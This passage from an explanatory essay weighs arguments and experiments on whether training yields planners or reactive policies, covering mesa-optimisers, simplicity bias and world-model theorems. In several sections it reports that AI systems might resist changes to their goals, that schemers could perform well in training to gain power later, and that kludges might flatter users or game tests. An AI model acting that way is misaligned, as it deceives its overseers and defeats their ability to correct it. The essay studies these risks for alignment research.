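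They see the same pattern in biology. Plants follow fairly simple policies that evolution tuned directly, and evolution had to spread that tuning over a wide range of conditions. Animals with nervous systems can do some of the optimisation themselves, using information about their immediate surroundings, which allows much more complex behaviour. Humans can find good policies even in environments entirely new to them.

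### What the toy model assumes

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every instance needs a completely distinct policy. Suppose instead that a tenth of the tuning helps in every instance, and training only has to divide the rest among them. For very large N, the total is then close to (10,000 − x²)/10 + x, and the best x is 5. However varied the environment becomes, the best amount of search never exceeds the optimum for ten instances in the original model.

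Some sharing of this kind is realistic, since a delivery robot that has learned not to drive into people can use that lesson on every delivery. But my modified formula also overstates the benefit of tuning, because it lets general lessons substitute for specific information. Learning to avoid people doesn't help the robot find out where Sam sits. The answer depends on how much of a good policy carries over from one instance to another.

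The other important assumption is that f does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues defend it by saying that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment, though they accept that the difficulty of building an optimiser will depend somewhat on the environment. If a more varied environment requires a larger world model, a useful planner should become harder to build as N rises. In the extreme case where f(x) = Nx², the total becomes 10,000/N − x² + x, and the best x is one half for any number of instances, so the tendency towards more search disappears.

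If the increase is milder, varied tasks still favour search. With f(x) = √N × x², the best x is √N/2 until it reaches the limit set by P. For a hundred instances that is 5 bits, compared with 50 in the original model, but it still rises with N. In general, when f(x) is proportional to x², varied tasks favour search as long as the effort needed to build the planner grows more slowly than the number of tasks. This seems plausible when many tasks share one world, since a floor plan of the office is the same length whether the robot delivers to one desk or to fifty. It seems less plausible when each new task is in a new building that the robot has to know in advance.

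It's also unclear what counts as one instance. Forty deliveries to the same desk could be one instance or forty, depending on whether the people in the corridor matter. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this vagueness and suggest varying diversity at one level of detail while holding the others constant. They also describe their account as a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* treats these arguments as "merely illustrative" and objects to people who infer that no inner alignment problem will arise if the assumptions fail. An inner alignment problem occurs when a mesa-optimizer pursues an objective other than the one its developers trained it on. The essay argues that, for safety, we should want a strong argument that this problem won't occur, and that a gap in one argument for expecting the problem isn't enough. That standard is reasonable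 for deciding whether to take precautions, but the dispute over Occam's razor is about which outcome is more likely. If the assumptions fail, the toy model gives us less reason to expect planners.

### Goals as explanations of behaviour

Simplicity can also favour goals when we predict an agent's behaviour, whatever algorithm it runs. Any behaviour fits some preference ordering over whole histories, so calling an agent a utility maximiser rules out no behaviour. One defender of utility theory suggested in a forum discussion that a simplicity prior could solve this problem. Assuming that an agent has simple goals and a simple world model leads to different predictions than assuming that it has a simple policy. The commenter expected the first assumption to generalise better for people in unusual situations who have time to think, and perhaps for highly capable agents in general.

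Suppose a neighbour walks to the station over the same bridge every morning. "She crosses the bridge at eight" is a short description of her policy. "She wants to catch a train and knows the streets" is longer once we include what she knows about the streets. But if the bridge closes, we can use the second description to predict her likely detour, whereas the first gives us no reason to expect one. The commenter's similar evidence was that we describe one another in terms of goals and beliefs as well as habits. We probably wouldn't bother if habits predicted behaviour well enough.

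This argument is convincing when applied to people, but the commenter was unsure what would extend it to all highly capable agents, and thought simple policies were still a good first approximation in many cases. Another participant agreed about people but thought this supported the ordinary notions of goals and beliefs, which are looser than utility functions. For example, many people try to follow moral rules, which can be very complicated to express as a utility function.

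A separate objection is that a short function may describe behaviour well without revealing any goals. For a language model, we may be able to find a fairly short mathematical function of its parameters and internal activity that each step of its computation minimises. That function would have the form of a utility function, but we couldn't use it to work out what the characters in the model's writing want or what the system will do over the long term. So a goal-based description supports the prediction of a detour only if it is short and also refers to things in the world, such as trains and stations.

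The commenter also applies the razor to our explanations, while Hubinger and colleagues apply it to algorithms that training might produce. So the commenter's argument doesn't show that training favours planners.

### Extending compression to the goals

Some defenders of the view expect that if training favours compact algorithms, it will produce a general problem-solving routine, which takes almost any goal and works out how to achieve it. The routine they have in mind could avoid comparing every possible sequence of actions, for example by breaking a problem into parts and reusing solutions to parts that come up often. It resembles the satellite navigation device described earlier. The routine's compactness is a reason to expect planning, but not any particular goal.

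In 2024, the AI researcher Richard Ngo claimed that more intelligent systems represent the world in more compressed ways, much as a scientist explains many observations with one theory. He argued that the same pressure applies to how systems represent their goals, and that it would push those goals towards extreme simplicity. The result could be a "squiggle-maximizer", an AI that tries to fill the universe with some tiny pattern that has no meaning for humans.

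Ngo discussed several objections himself. One is that heavily compressed knowledge is difficult to use. In principle, all of chemistry follows from the Standard Model of particle physics, but even a very intelligent system would store many chemical facts to save the time of deriving them. Learning a powerful theory may therefore increase the total knowledge a system stores, since it keeps the facts and adds the theory.

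He responded by replacing compression with what he calls *systematicity*, the extent to which a system organises its representations in a hierarchy, so that it could derive the lower ones from a few simple ones at the top. His example is a park ranger who knows many facts about the local animals and then learns about evolution. She doesn't forget the facts, but she can now group them under ideas such as kin altruism and better predict how an animal new to the park will behave. This is more plausible than the original claim, but it no longer supports the conclusion that the more intelligent system has a shorter description, because a systematic mind could have a longer description overall than an unsystematic one.

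Another objection is that reality constrains beliefs much more than goals, so intelligence might simplify beliefs but not goals. Ngo replied that the boundary between the two is fuzzy, since having Y as a goal because it is a means to X is roughly the same as believing that Y would be good for X. He also argued that an agent with many conflicting goals will struggle to act coherently. If it pursues its goals hard, it will keep running into cases that its concepts don't clearly cover. Deciding each case arbitrarily would make its goals more and more complicated, so it has reason to look for general principles, as moral philosophers do.

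The first reply works better for means than for ends. Evidence can show that Y does not lead to X, but it is less clear what evidence would correct the belief that X is good in itself. The second reply gives a reason to organise one's goals, but organised goals need not be very simple. The robot that weighs hot coffee against clean floors can resolve every conflict between them and still care about both.

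Critics in the comment threads argued that Ngo was confusing the simplicity of a goal with the simplicity of its representation. For example, an AI whose goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the integers 1 to 10 might learn the concept of an even number. It could then represent its goal more briefly, as "pick an even number", but the goal itself would be unchanged because the AI would still accept the same five numbers.

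Ngo replied that not every goal survives such a change. Someone who believes the earth is flat might want to reach its edge. After learning it is round, they could keep this exact goal only by keeping a complicated picture of a world that doesn't exist. They would more naturally adopt a goal that is simple in terms of their new beliefs, such as going into space. Even "air" becomes an awkward concept once one knows it is a mixture of gases, because one has to decide which other mixtures count as air. Ngo expects the pressure that simplifies a system's concepts to favour simple answers to such questions.

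His critic still expected most goals to change only slightly. The flat earth example shows that learning can force a goal to change, but it is unusual because the thing the person wanted turned out not to exist. Coffee would still exist after a robot learned chemistry, even if the robot then had to decide whether decaffeinated coffee counts. Ngo's reply therefore shows that goals can shift as understanding improves, but not that they will keep shifting until they are extremely simple.

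Another commenter pointed out that more intelligent creatures also represent more things. A dog's goals seem more complex than a single-celled organism's, and a human's more complex than a dog's. A great mathematician may want to prove theorems that most people can't understand. A more intelligent mind might represent each goal more concisely while its whole collection of goals grows. Ngo reported that his mind often tries to simplify his moral goals, but a critic replied that growing wiser had made theirs more complicated.

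Ngo found it plausible that the process would stop early. People will try to prevent AI systems from acquiring such goals, and the systems may also resist acquiring them. A system has a reason to keep its current goals, even if doing so makes it somewhat less intelligent. He noted that this resistance could remain effective however intelligent the system became, though it lowers the likelihood of squiggle-maximizers more than that of systems with other harmful goals.

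Compression could also preserve goals that depend on context. A critic of the compression view argued that a system doesn't have to memorise a separate goal for each situation. It could store a compact rule that generates a suitable goal from the situation, and then plan towards that goal. If a search procedure is shorter than a list of plans, such a rule may be shorter than a list of goals.

### What the view predicts

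According to Hubinger and colleagues, training on more varied tasks should produce more planning, provided the tasks share enough structure for one search method to cover them. One supporter of the compression argument expected general search only from training on an enormous range of tasks. This supporter thought a system trained solely to make people smile would be more likely to learn separate reactions to different situations, because it would gain nothing from a more general method. Restricting each system to a narrow job should therefore make planners less likely.

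Tasks that involve people may also favour planning because people often plan, and a system that predicts them may need to represent how planning works. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the system could reuse the same machinery to make its own choices. This could apply even to a system that never deals with people directly, if people produced its training data.

On this view, planning should not arise where a few fixed rules are enough. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of tic-tac-toe, which a player can master with simple rules such as completing a line when they already hold two of its squares. The same rules cover all of the game's thousands of positions, so search would add complexity without improving play.

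The two arguments lead to different expectations for a network trained on a single long maze. In the worked version of the toy model, the best amount of search when N = 1 is half a bit out of about 10,000, so training should do nearly all the solving and leave the network with a stored path. The compression argument allows for a general maze-solver even in this case, if the pressure towards short descriptions is strong enough. One could test this by giving the trained network a second maze.

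## The view that simplicity settles little

Both arguments so far depend on the assumption that training will produce the simpler algorithm. People who hold a third view accept Occam's razor but doubt this assumption. The difference in simplicity may be tiny compared with the size of a modern network, and the result of training also depends on other things, above all how well a system performs.

### How much a simpler goal saves

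Carlsmith tried to put numbers on a related question, which is whether simplicity favours schemers. Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to scheme, so training could choose the simplest goal from a very large set. A system that wants exactly what its developers intended must have one particular goal, which may be complicated. Hubinger's toy analysis of this comparison adds up three parts:

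complexity of the algorithm = complexity of the world model + complexity of the search procedure + complexity of the goal.

The analysis assumes that every system has the same world model and search procedure, so only the goals make a difference.

Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters a goal could take up. Suppose a language model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters on average. A system whose goal needed only one parameter would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the network.

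Even this overstates the saving, because a system that deals with people needs the concept of honesty whatever its goals are. The only added complexity comes from turning a concept the network already has into a goal. Researchers often picture this as a pointer, an instruction such as "go for that", which refers to a concept without storing it again. Carlsmith's example is wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Representing it may take more parameters than representing pleasure, but once a system has both concepts, pursuing wabi-sabi doesn't obviously take more machinery than pursuing pleasure.

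Pointers could still differ in length if the network stored its concepts in something like a numbered list, with shorter numbers for some concepts than for others. But 50 bits are enough to give a separate number to each of 2^50 concepts, or about a million billion. At one parameter per bit, pointing to a goal of average simplicity instead of the simplest one would take at most about 50 more parameters, or one part in twenty billion of the network.

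These figures compare planners with other planners, so they are most relevant to whether a planner's goal stays fixed. A planner with a separate pointer for each of a hundred contexts would need about 5,000 bits for them, which is still a negligible share of a trillion parameters. It would also have to recognise the contexts, but it probably needs to do that anyway. The figures are less relevant to whether a system plans at all, because a reactive policy has no search procedure and may have a much smaller world model, and Carlsmith's estimate covers neither difference.

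Carlsmith is also sceptical of a prediction that follows from the simplicity argument. If training selects very hard for simple goals, and the path it takes doesn't matter, it should produce a system with the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever the training task was. If that goal happened to be maximising hydrogen, even a system trained only to collect gold coins would end up with it. One could reply that goals related to the training task are simpler for the network to adopt because it has used the relevant concepts so much. But the goal that the developers intended is also closely related to the task, so it would be simpler to adopt for the same reason.

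Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the advantage may be very small. He is also wary of the theory behind such arguments, because it is often unclear what "simple" means and whether training selects for it. In the trivial sense described earlier, calling schemers simple would only repeat the claim that there are many ways to be one.

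### What experiments have found about simplicity bias

Whether training favours simple functions is partly an empirical question. A group at Oxford has studied it by repeatedly setting a network's parameters at random and recording which function each setting produces.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, start from a practical relative of the Levin bound, where P(f) is the probability that random parameters give the function f:

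P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is a computable approximation to Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the type of network but not on f. A smaller a means a weaker penalty on complexity. With b = 0, a function with complexity 30 has a probability of at most about one in a billion if a = 1, but at most one in 32,768 if a = 0.5.

The bound applies only if the rule that turns parameters into functions is simple and many parameter settings give the same function. Neural networks meet both conditions. But Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that the argument only describes the form a bias would take if a network had one. It doesn't prove that the bias exists, so they looked for it experimentally.

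Their main test used a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, like a robot with seven sensors that always turns either left or right. The sensors have 2^7 = 128 possible combinations of readings, and the robot can turn left or right for each, so there are 2^128 possible policies, or about 3 × 10^38. In the largest run, the researchers drew ten billion sets of parameters and counted how often each policy appeared. If all policies were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead, the frequencies closely followed a curve on which the most common policy appears about once in 89 draws. By extending this curve to policies too rare to appear in the sample, they estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

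The researchers wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones and measured its complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which detects repeated pieces much as a file-compression program does. All the functions with high probability had low complexity on this measure. Probability also correlated with other complexity measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula that expresses the function.

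Engineers train large networks with gradient descent rather than by drawing parameters at random until some work, so these results matter only if the two methods find similar functions. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do. For functions that fit the training data, they compared the probability that gradient descent finds a given function with the probability of getting it by drawing parameters at random and keeping only the draws that fit. The second probability is a Bayesian posterior, because it starts with the prior P(f) and rules out every function that the data contradict.

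In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, then recorded how it labelled 100 new images. There are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible labellings, and a network this large could in principle produce any of them while making no mistakes on the training images. The researchers trained the network by gradient descent a million times from random starting points, and took a million samples from an approximation to the Bayesian posterior. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both methods. The two samples shared 913 labellings, which made up 97.70 per cent of the probability for gradient descent and 99.96 per cent for Bayesian sampling. On average, gradient descent mislabelled 1.88 per cent of the new images and Bayesian sampling 1.61 per cent.

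The agreement also held for pictures of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, and for several network designs and variants of gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues conclude that most of a network's preference for simple functions exists before training, and that the choice of training method has smaller effects. But they could compare only functions common enough to appear in their samples. They conjecture that gradient descent also avoids the very rare functions, those with many errors, as strongly as Bayesian sampling does.

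In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), three members of the group and a new co-author used networks whose bias toward simple functions weakens when the initial parameters come from a wider range. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs in the seven-sensor task and tested them on the other 64. The strongly biased networks did much better when the target function was simple, and both types did badly when it was very complex. A learner that chose at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

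Even under the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. That still wasn't enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), this growth cancels out and every level of complexity has about the same total probability, as happened with the robot's fixed and context-dependent goals earlier. The strongly biased network came close to this. If P(f) falls only as 2^(−0.9K), functions that are 100 bits more complex have 2^10 = 1,024 times as much probability in total.

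Equal totals weaken the razor as a guide to broad classes of system. Simple functions as a group are then no more likely than complex ones, even though one particular simple function is much more likely than one particular complex function. Suppose the behaviour of planners typically has a complexity of 100 bits and that of reactive policies 200. The extra 100 bits would not by themselves make reactive behaviour less likely overall. The likelihood of each type would depend on how many functions of that type there are at each level of complexity, and how many of them perform well.

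### From small classifiers to agents

All these experiments used networks that classify inputs, so no network had to take a series of actions whose effects depended on one another, as an agent delivering coffee must. The exact calculations were possible only because the functions were small enough to write out as a table, or because the researchers looked at labels for a hundred images or fewer.

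The experiments also identify a function by its outputs. If a planner and a reactive policy would choose the same action in every situation, they count as one function, and P(f) includes both networks that search and networks that look up stored responses. A bias over functions could therefore help to predict what a system will do in unfamiliar situations, where planners and reactive policies may act differently, but it can't show which kind of algorithm the system uses when both kinds would act the same way.

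The choice of complexity measure causes another problem. A Lempel–Ziv measure detects repetition, but a short program can produce a string with hardly any, such as a list of prime numbers. A route-finder's decisions, written out as a table, might have just as little repetition, in which case the planner's behaviour would count as complex even if the planner itself were very short. For images, the group measured how many inputs lie close to another input that gets a different answer. A planner could also score as complex on that measure, because one shut door can change the best first turn.

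The compression argument for planners depends on a bias towards short programs, even slow ones, and these experiments did not test for that bias. If anything, a preference for functions with repetitive tables might favour simple reactions. The 2025 study also suggests that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases introduced by the training method, in addition to the simplicity bias present at the start.

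### What gradient descent can reach

Gradient descent works by small improvements, so it can miss a simple, high-scoring algorithm that no series of such improvements leads to. For the coffee robot, a map and a way of finding routes are each useless without the other. A stored response such as "turn left at the lifts" can help as soon as the robot has it, so training can add such responses one by one, each improving the score.

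This favours reactive policies early in training, but planning may also develop through useful intermediate stages. A robot that can predict what is behind the next door will make slightly better choices, and one that can predict two doors ahead may do better still. A language model can acquire much of a world model just by learning to predict text, before anyone rewards it for reaching a goal. Later training only has to connect parts that already exist.

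A function of seven yes-or-no inputs can be hard to reach by one training method and easy by another. On the seven-sensor task, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that plain gradient descent never reached a perfect training score, so they had to use variants of it. Mingard and colleagues found that drawing parameters at random, which follows no path, gave nearly the same functions as gradient descent. This might suggest that the path matters little, but their main comparison used a task that gradient descent solves easily.

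What training produces also depends on where it starts. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that language models first learn to simulate many different characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, later training starts from characters the model can already play, instead of choosing freely among all algorithms that score well. People in ordinary writing have habits and make plans, and what they want often depends on the circumstances. The account therefore doesn't clearly favour either reactive policies or planners with fixed goals, but it makes the length of the shortest possible program less relevant to predicting what training produces.

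### The cost of thinking

At each decision, a planner has to work out what a reactive policy has already stored. Carlsmith estimates how much computation similar reasoning takes for schemers, which must work out that performing well now will help them gain power later. In a hypothetical network that performs at most 10,000 sequential steps per input, ten steps of extra reasoning would use about 0.1 per cent of the available computation. By his earlier estimate, a more complicated goal takes at most an extra 0.0001 per cent of the parameters. He would find it strange if the saving in parameters outweighed the loss of computation, so he thinks speed probably counts against schemers more than simplicity counts in their favour.

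The comparison is rough because computation and parameters are different resources, and a network may have plenty of one and little of the other. Carlsmith himself calls the calculation hazy. A network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its other work, or store the conclusion instead of deriving it again.

Remembering conclusions could also turn a system into a different kind of system. Carlsmith notes that once a system has stored the conclusion "do well in training", gradient descent might fix that conclusion in place and remove the goal that originally led to it. Similarly, if a coffee robot plans the same route every morning and training rewards speed, training could gradually replace the planning with stored turns, leaving a reactive policy for familiar routes.

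Carlsmith also considers whether a distant goal makes an agent worse at its immediate task. He imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years. One does it for a large payment at the end, which he will spend on making paperclips, and the other loves stacking bricks. Carlsmith would bet on the brick-lover, who is likely to develop more tastes and habits that suit the work. If the same holds for AI, a system full of task-specific heuristics could outperform one that derives each action from a distant goal. He gives this argument little weight, partly because people often do very well at things they care about only as a means to something else.

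Differences of this size matter only if training puts enough pressure on the model to be efficient. If that pressure is weak, saving 0.1 per cent of computation or 0.0001 per cent of parameters may matter less than when the developers happen to stop training. Carlsmith therefore thinks both factors could easily be "in the noise", and he doesn't find any of these arguments highly forceful.

### Network depth and written reasoning

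A feedforward network can plan only a limited distance ahead, because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers in sequence. If looking one junction further ahead takes two layers, a network with twenty layers can look at most ten junctions ahead. A wide network can consider several routes at once, but it would have to cover all 59,049 routes in the earlier ten-junction example. Such a network would do better to rely on stored responses, or to look a few steps ahead and use a learned estimate of how good each resulting position is.

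Written reasoning loosens this limit. When a language model writes intermediate steps before it answers, it runs through all its layers again for each word fragment and can build on what it has already written. In Carlsmith's example, writing a hundred fragments would raise the maximum number of sequential steps from 10,000 to a million. Ten steps of extra reasoning would then use only 0.001 per cent of the available computation. The model can also write down a plan and refer back to it instead of working it out again for each word. Leading language models now routinely reason in writing before they answer, so network depth is a much weaker reason to expect them to be reactive.

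Developers can influence this trade-off. Carlsmith mentions proposals to put models under time pressure, limit their computation, or make them plan in writing that people can read. Time pressure should favour stored heuristics. Written planning would allow long plans but make them easier to inspect. Such measures may also make a model less capable, so competing developers may be reluctant to adopt them.

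### Selection by behaviour

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioral selection model*, which predicts an AI's motives from what its actions in training lead to. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, restates the main idea, which concerns cognitive patterns (roughly, the parts of a system's thinking that choose its actions). Some actions cause training to keep or strengthen the pattern that chose them. The model predicts that the patterns whose actions do this most are the most likely to influence behaviour after training.

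Several very different patterns can meet this standard. A *fitness-seeker* wants to be selected, or wants something closely connected to selection, such as reward. A schemer wants long-term power and tries to be selected to get it. A *kludge* wants a collection of things that led to selection in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that merely produces the answers a test expects. The kludge resembles the bundle of context-dependent goals in the case for reactive policies, although it could still plan for each thing it wants.

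If there is one best way to behave in training, all three patterns will produce it, even if it involves exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They may behave differently later, when new options appear. A capable system motivated by reward has a reason to find new ways of getting it, while a kludge tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently. Selection by behaviour can therefore explain why a system acts as it does in training without determining its motive. Simplicity could decide between motives that perform equally well, but so could speed or the path that gradient descent took.

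The follow-up acknowledges that the model leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motives, which the author thinks might be the main cause of those motives. The author also expects motives to change after training, especially if systems gain better memory and communicate more with one another. Culture has similarly shaped much of what people want. If this is right, the length of the algorithm that training produces may be a poor guide to what the system eventually wants.

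### Weighing the prior against the data

Suppose that training behaves exactly like Bayesian inference with a simplicity prior, and that the planner's description is 50 bits longer than the reactive policy's. The prior odds against the planner are then 2^50 to 1, or about a million billion to one, and the evidence would have to favour the planner by more than that ratio to overcome the preference for simplicity.

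Now suppose that the planner succeeds in every training episode, while the reactive policy succeeds in half of them at random. Training keeps only policies that have never failed. The reactive policy has a probability of (1/2)^n of surviving n episodes, so after n successes the odds are

planner : reactive policy = 2^(−50) / (1/2)^n = 2^(n − 50).

Fifty episodes cancel the handicap, and after sixty the odds favour the planner by 1,024 to 1. The 2025 Oxford study uses the same kind of formula, multiplying the prior P(f) by (1 − ε)^m, where ε is the function's error rate and m is the number of training examples. In the seven-sensor experiments, an approximation based on this formula predicted the main patterns in the complexity of the learned functions.

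The number of episodes needed rises quickly as the reactive policy gets better:

| Success rate of the reactive policy | Evidence per episode, in bits | Episodes needed to cancel 50 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50 |
| 90% | 0.152 | about 330 |
| 99% | 0.0145 | about 3,450 |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | about 34,600 |
| 100% | 0 | no number is enough |

Even small differences in performance can outweigh a simpler description over a long training run. A reactive policy that fails about once in 29,000 attempts would lose a 50-bit advantage in description length over a million episodes. A larger advantage takes proportionally more evidence to overcome. If the planner needed an extra million bits for its search procedure, offsetting them would take a million episodes in which the reactive policy succeeded only half the time. The same calculation applies in reverse if the planner has the shorter description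 but performs worse.

The calculation may overstate the power of the data. It treats the reactive policy as fixed, but training could add a new response for each situation in which the policy fails. If each repair takes 5 bits, ten repairs would use up the policy's 50-bit advantage, so repairing a few kinds of recurring failure would leave most of that advantage intact. Real training also tolerates some failures, so each episode provides less evidence.

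If the planner and the reactive policy never differ in training, the odds between them depend only on the prior. Both agents succeed every time on the route from A to D, so each episode multiplies the odds by one, and a million episodes leave them unchanged. Developers could change this by putting an obstacle on the route, but only if they think of one that the two would handle differently.

This case is also the hardest one for the view that simplicity settles little. Carlsmith treats 50 parameters out of a trillion as a negligible difference, but under a simplicity prior 50 bits shift the odds by a factor of a million billion. Counting the networks that implement each algorithm, as defenders of the compression argument do, gives the same factor. A tiny fraction of the network can therefore be decisive if training samples networks this way, which Carlsmith doesn't assume. The Oxford experiments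 support something like this assumption for small classifiers, but they don't show that the training of a large agent is sensitive to 50 extra bits in its goal or search procedure.

When two algorithms perform equally well, the effective prior includes simplicity and everything else that makes training more likely to produce one than the other. A planner with a description 50 bits shorter than a reactive policy's would be favoured by a factor of 2^50 on simplicity alone. But if other factors made gradient descent 2^60 times less likely to reach the planner, training would still be 1,024 times more likely to produce the reactive policy.

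## Whether long-horizon competence requires a world model in any case

The argument for reactive policies assumes that only planners need the added complexity of a world model. If a reactive policy needs the same information to do well at long tasks, both have that complexity, and it is no reason to expect one rather than the other. Richens and colleagues proved a result to this effect for a simple class of environments, showing that one can reconstruct how the environment works from the choices of any sufficiently capable agent, whatever algorithm produces those choices.

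### What the theorem assumes

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes. For example, an office would qualify if it had no one-way doors and its doors stuck equally often every day.

A goal specifies states the agent must reach or actions it must take, whether now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence, to a depth of n sub-goals, and can include alternatives. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine, through a series of steps that may each fail, or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely each step is to work.

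The agent is goal-conditioned, like the satellite navigation device. If its failure rate is δ, it must achieve every goal up to depth n at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. For example, if the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.04 must achieve it at least 48 per cent of the time. The theorem makes no assumptions about the agent's training or internal design.

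Theorem 1 limits the error of P̂, the estimate of P that one can compute from the policy:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, the formula gives these limits:

| Goal depth n | Largest error if δ = 0.04 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | no useful limit |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

A limit of 0.36 is weak because it allows any estimate from 0.14 to 0.86. At depth 500, the limit is fairly tight even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent.

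The theorem requires less of the agent for rare events. If a door sticks one time in a hundred, the error bound at depth 50 with δ = 0.04 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent's policy need not distinguish that door from one that never sticks.

### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose the coffee robot gets through a sticking kitchen door with probability P each time it tries. Someone who wants to find P from the robot's behaviour can offer it a choice between two goals:

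- turn left now, then try the door ten times and get through at most k times;
- turn right now, then try the door ten times and get through more than k times.

The opening turn commits the robot to one of the two. "More than k" is the better bet when k is small, and "at most k" is better when k is large. If P = 0.7, the chances of success are as follows:

| k | At most k (turn left) | More than k (turn right) | Better opening turn |
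|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

A perfect agent starts turning left at k = 7. The method subtracts a half and divides by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of 6.5/10 = 0.65. More attempts make the estimate finer but the goal deeper. Each attempt adds two sub-goals (returning to the door and getting the required result), and the opening turn adds one more, so a goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21.

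An agent with δ = 0.04 must also switch at 7, because turning left at k = 6 would cut its chance of success from 0.65 to 0.35. An agent with δ = 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75.

Skill at finding routes makes no difference to these bets, because the goals have no deadline and the robot can always get back to the door eventually. The choice between the two options therefore depends only on P. This simplifies the proof but makes the goals strange. A robot could be excellent at deliveries but hopeless at "get through at most seven times in ten", and the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

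Richens and colleagues note that the proof needs only n such goals for each probability, not every goal of depth n, and they expect other sets of goals to work too. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* uses simpler goals in its proof, in which the agent chooses between succeeding r times in a row and failing s times in a row. If P is the probability of success on each try, a perfect agent prefers the run of successes when P^r is greater than (1 − P)^s, so varying r and s narrows down P. The error shrinks roughly as log n / n, faster than in Theorem 1. A run of successes also resembles an ordinary long task, where every step has to work.

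### Agents that look one step ahead

Theorem 1 gives no useful limit for goals of depth one, so Richens and colleagues proved Theorem 2 to find out whether myopic agents need a model. Theorem 2 covers agents that are optimal at goals they must achieve on the very next step, and shows that their policies place no limit on any single transition probability.

This is because a myopic agent only needs to rank its actions. To reach the kitchen on the next step, it has to know that turning left is more likely to work than turning right, but not whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so any list of choices is compatible with any value of P from 0 to 1.

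Agent 1 on the route from A to D is short-sighted in this way because its goal is only the next state. But an agent can be reactive without being myopic, since "reactive" describes how it computes its actions and "myopic" describes which goals it can achieve. An agent whose training stored good responses for goals of depth 500 would be one example, and Theorem 1 would apply to it.

### Recovering a model from simulated agents

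Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most 5 possible outcomes in any state. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of up to 600 repetitions, the mean error fell from 0.155 for the agents with the least experience to 0.031 for those with the most.

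The error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the greatest depth at which the agents' average failure rate stayed at 4 per cent. This is the same scaling as in Theorem 1, even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's condition. Good average performance was enough in this environment. Asking the most experienced agents about longer goals reduced the error from 0.066 with 10 repetitions to 0.031 with 200, after which the error levelled off, presumably because their own knowledge was no more accurate than that.

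All of these agents were planners that built an explicit model from experience and used it to choose actions, although the recovery method had no access to that model. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model acquires one anyway. The evidence about such agents comes from the theorem and from studies that look for models in a network's internal activity.

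### Random choices, hidden states and memory

Theorem 1 covers agents that never randomise and always see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* removes both restrictions. Its result for agents that randomise requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a fair coin at every either-or choice would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent while revealing nothing about the environment. The limit on the error is also looser, at 0.044 instead of 0.032 when P = 0.5, δ = 0.04 and the depth is about 500.

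The extension to hidden states is less informative than it sounds. It applies even to a robot whose sensors always give the same reading, because the goals have no deadline and refer to the true state of the world. A blind robot that wanders at random will eventually make its ten attempts at the door without noticing, so its only real decision is the opening turn. The paper suggests that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. It also notes that if goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state, an optimal agent may not need to know the transition probabilities.

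Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that works in several environments without being told which one it is in. Suppose two buildings have identical lifts, but the kitchen is to the left in one and to the right in the other. A robot that does well in both must remember something that tells them apart. Suppose also that every good route passes the lifts, a wrong turn there loses the robot 10 points, and its average score in each building is within 1 point of the best possible. If delayed rewards are not discounted and the two buildings were equally likely beforehand, the paper's theorem implies that someone who could read the robot's memory at the lifts could identify the building at least 90 per cent of the time.

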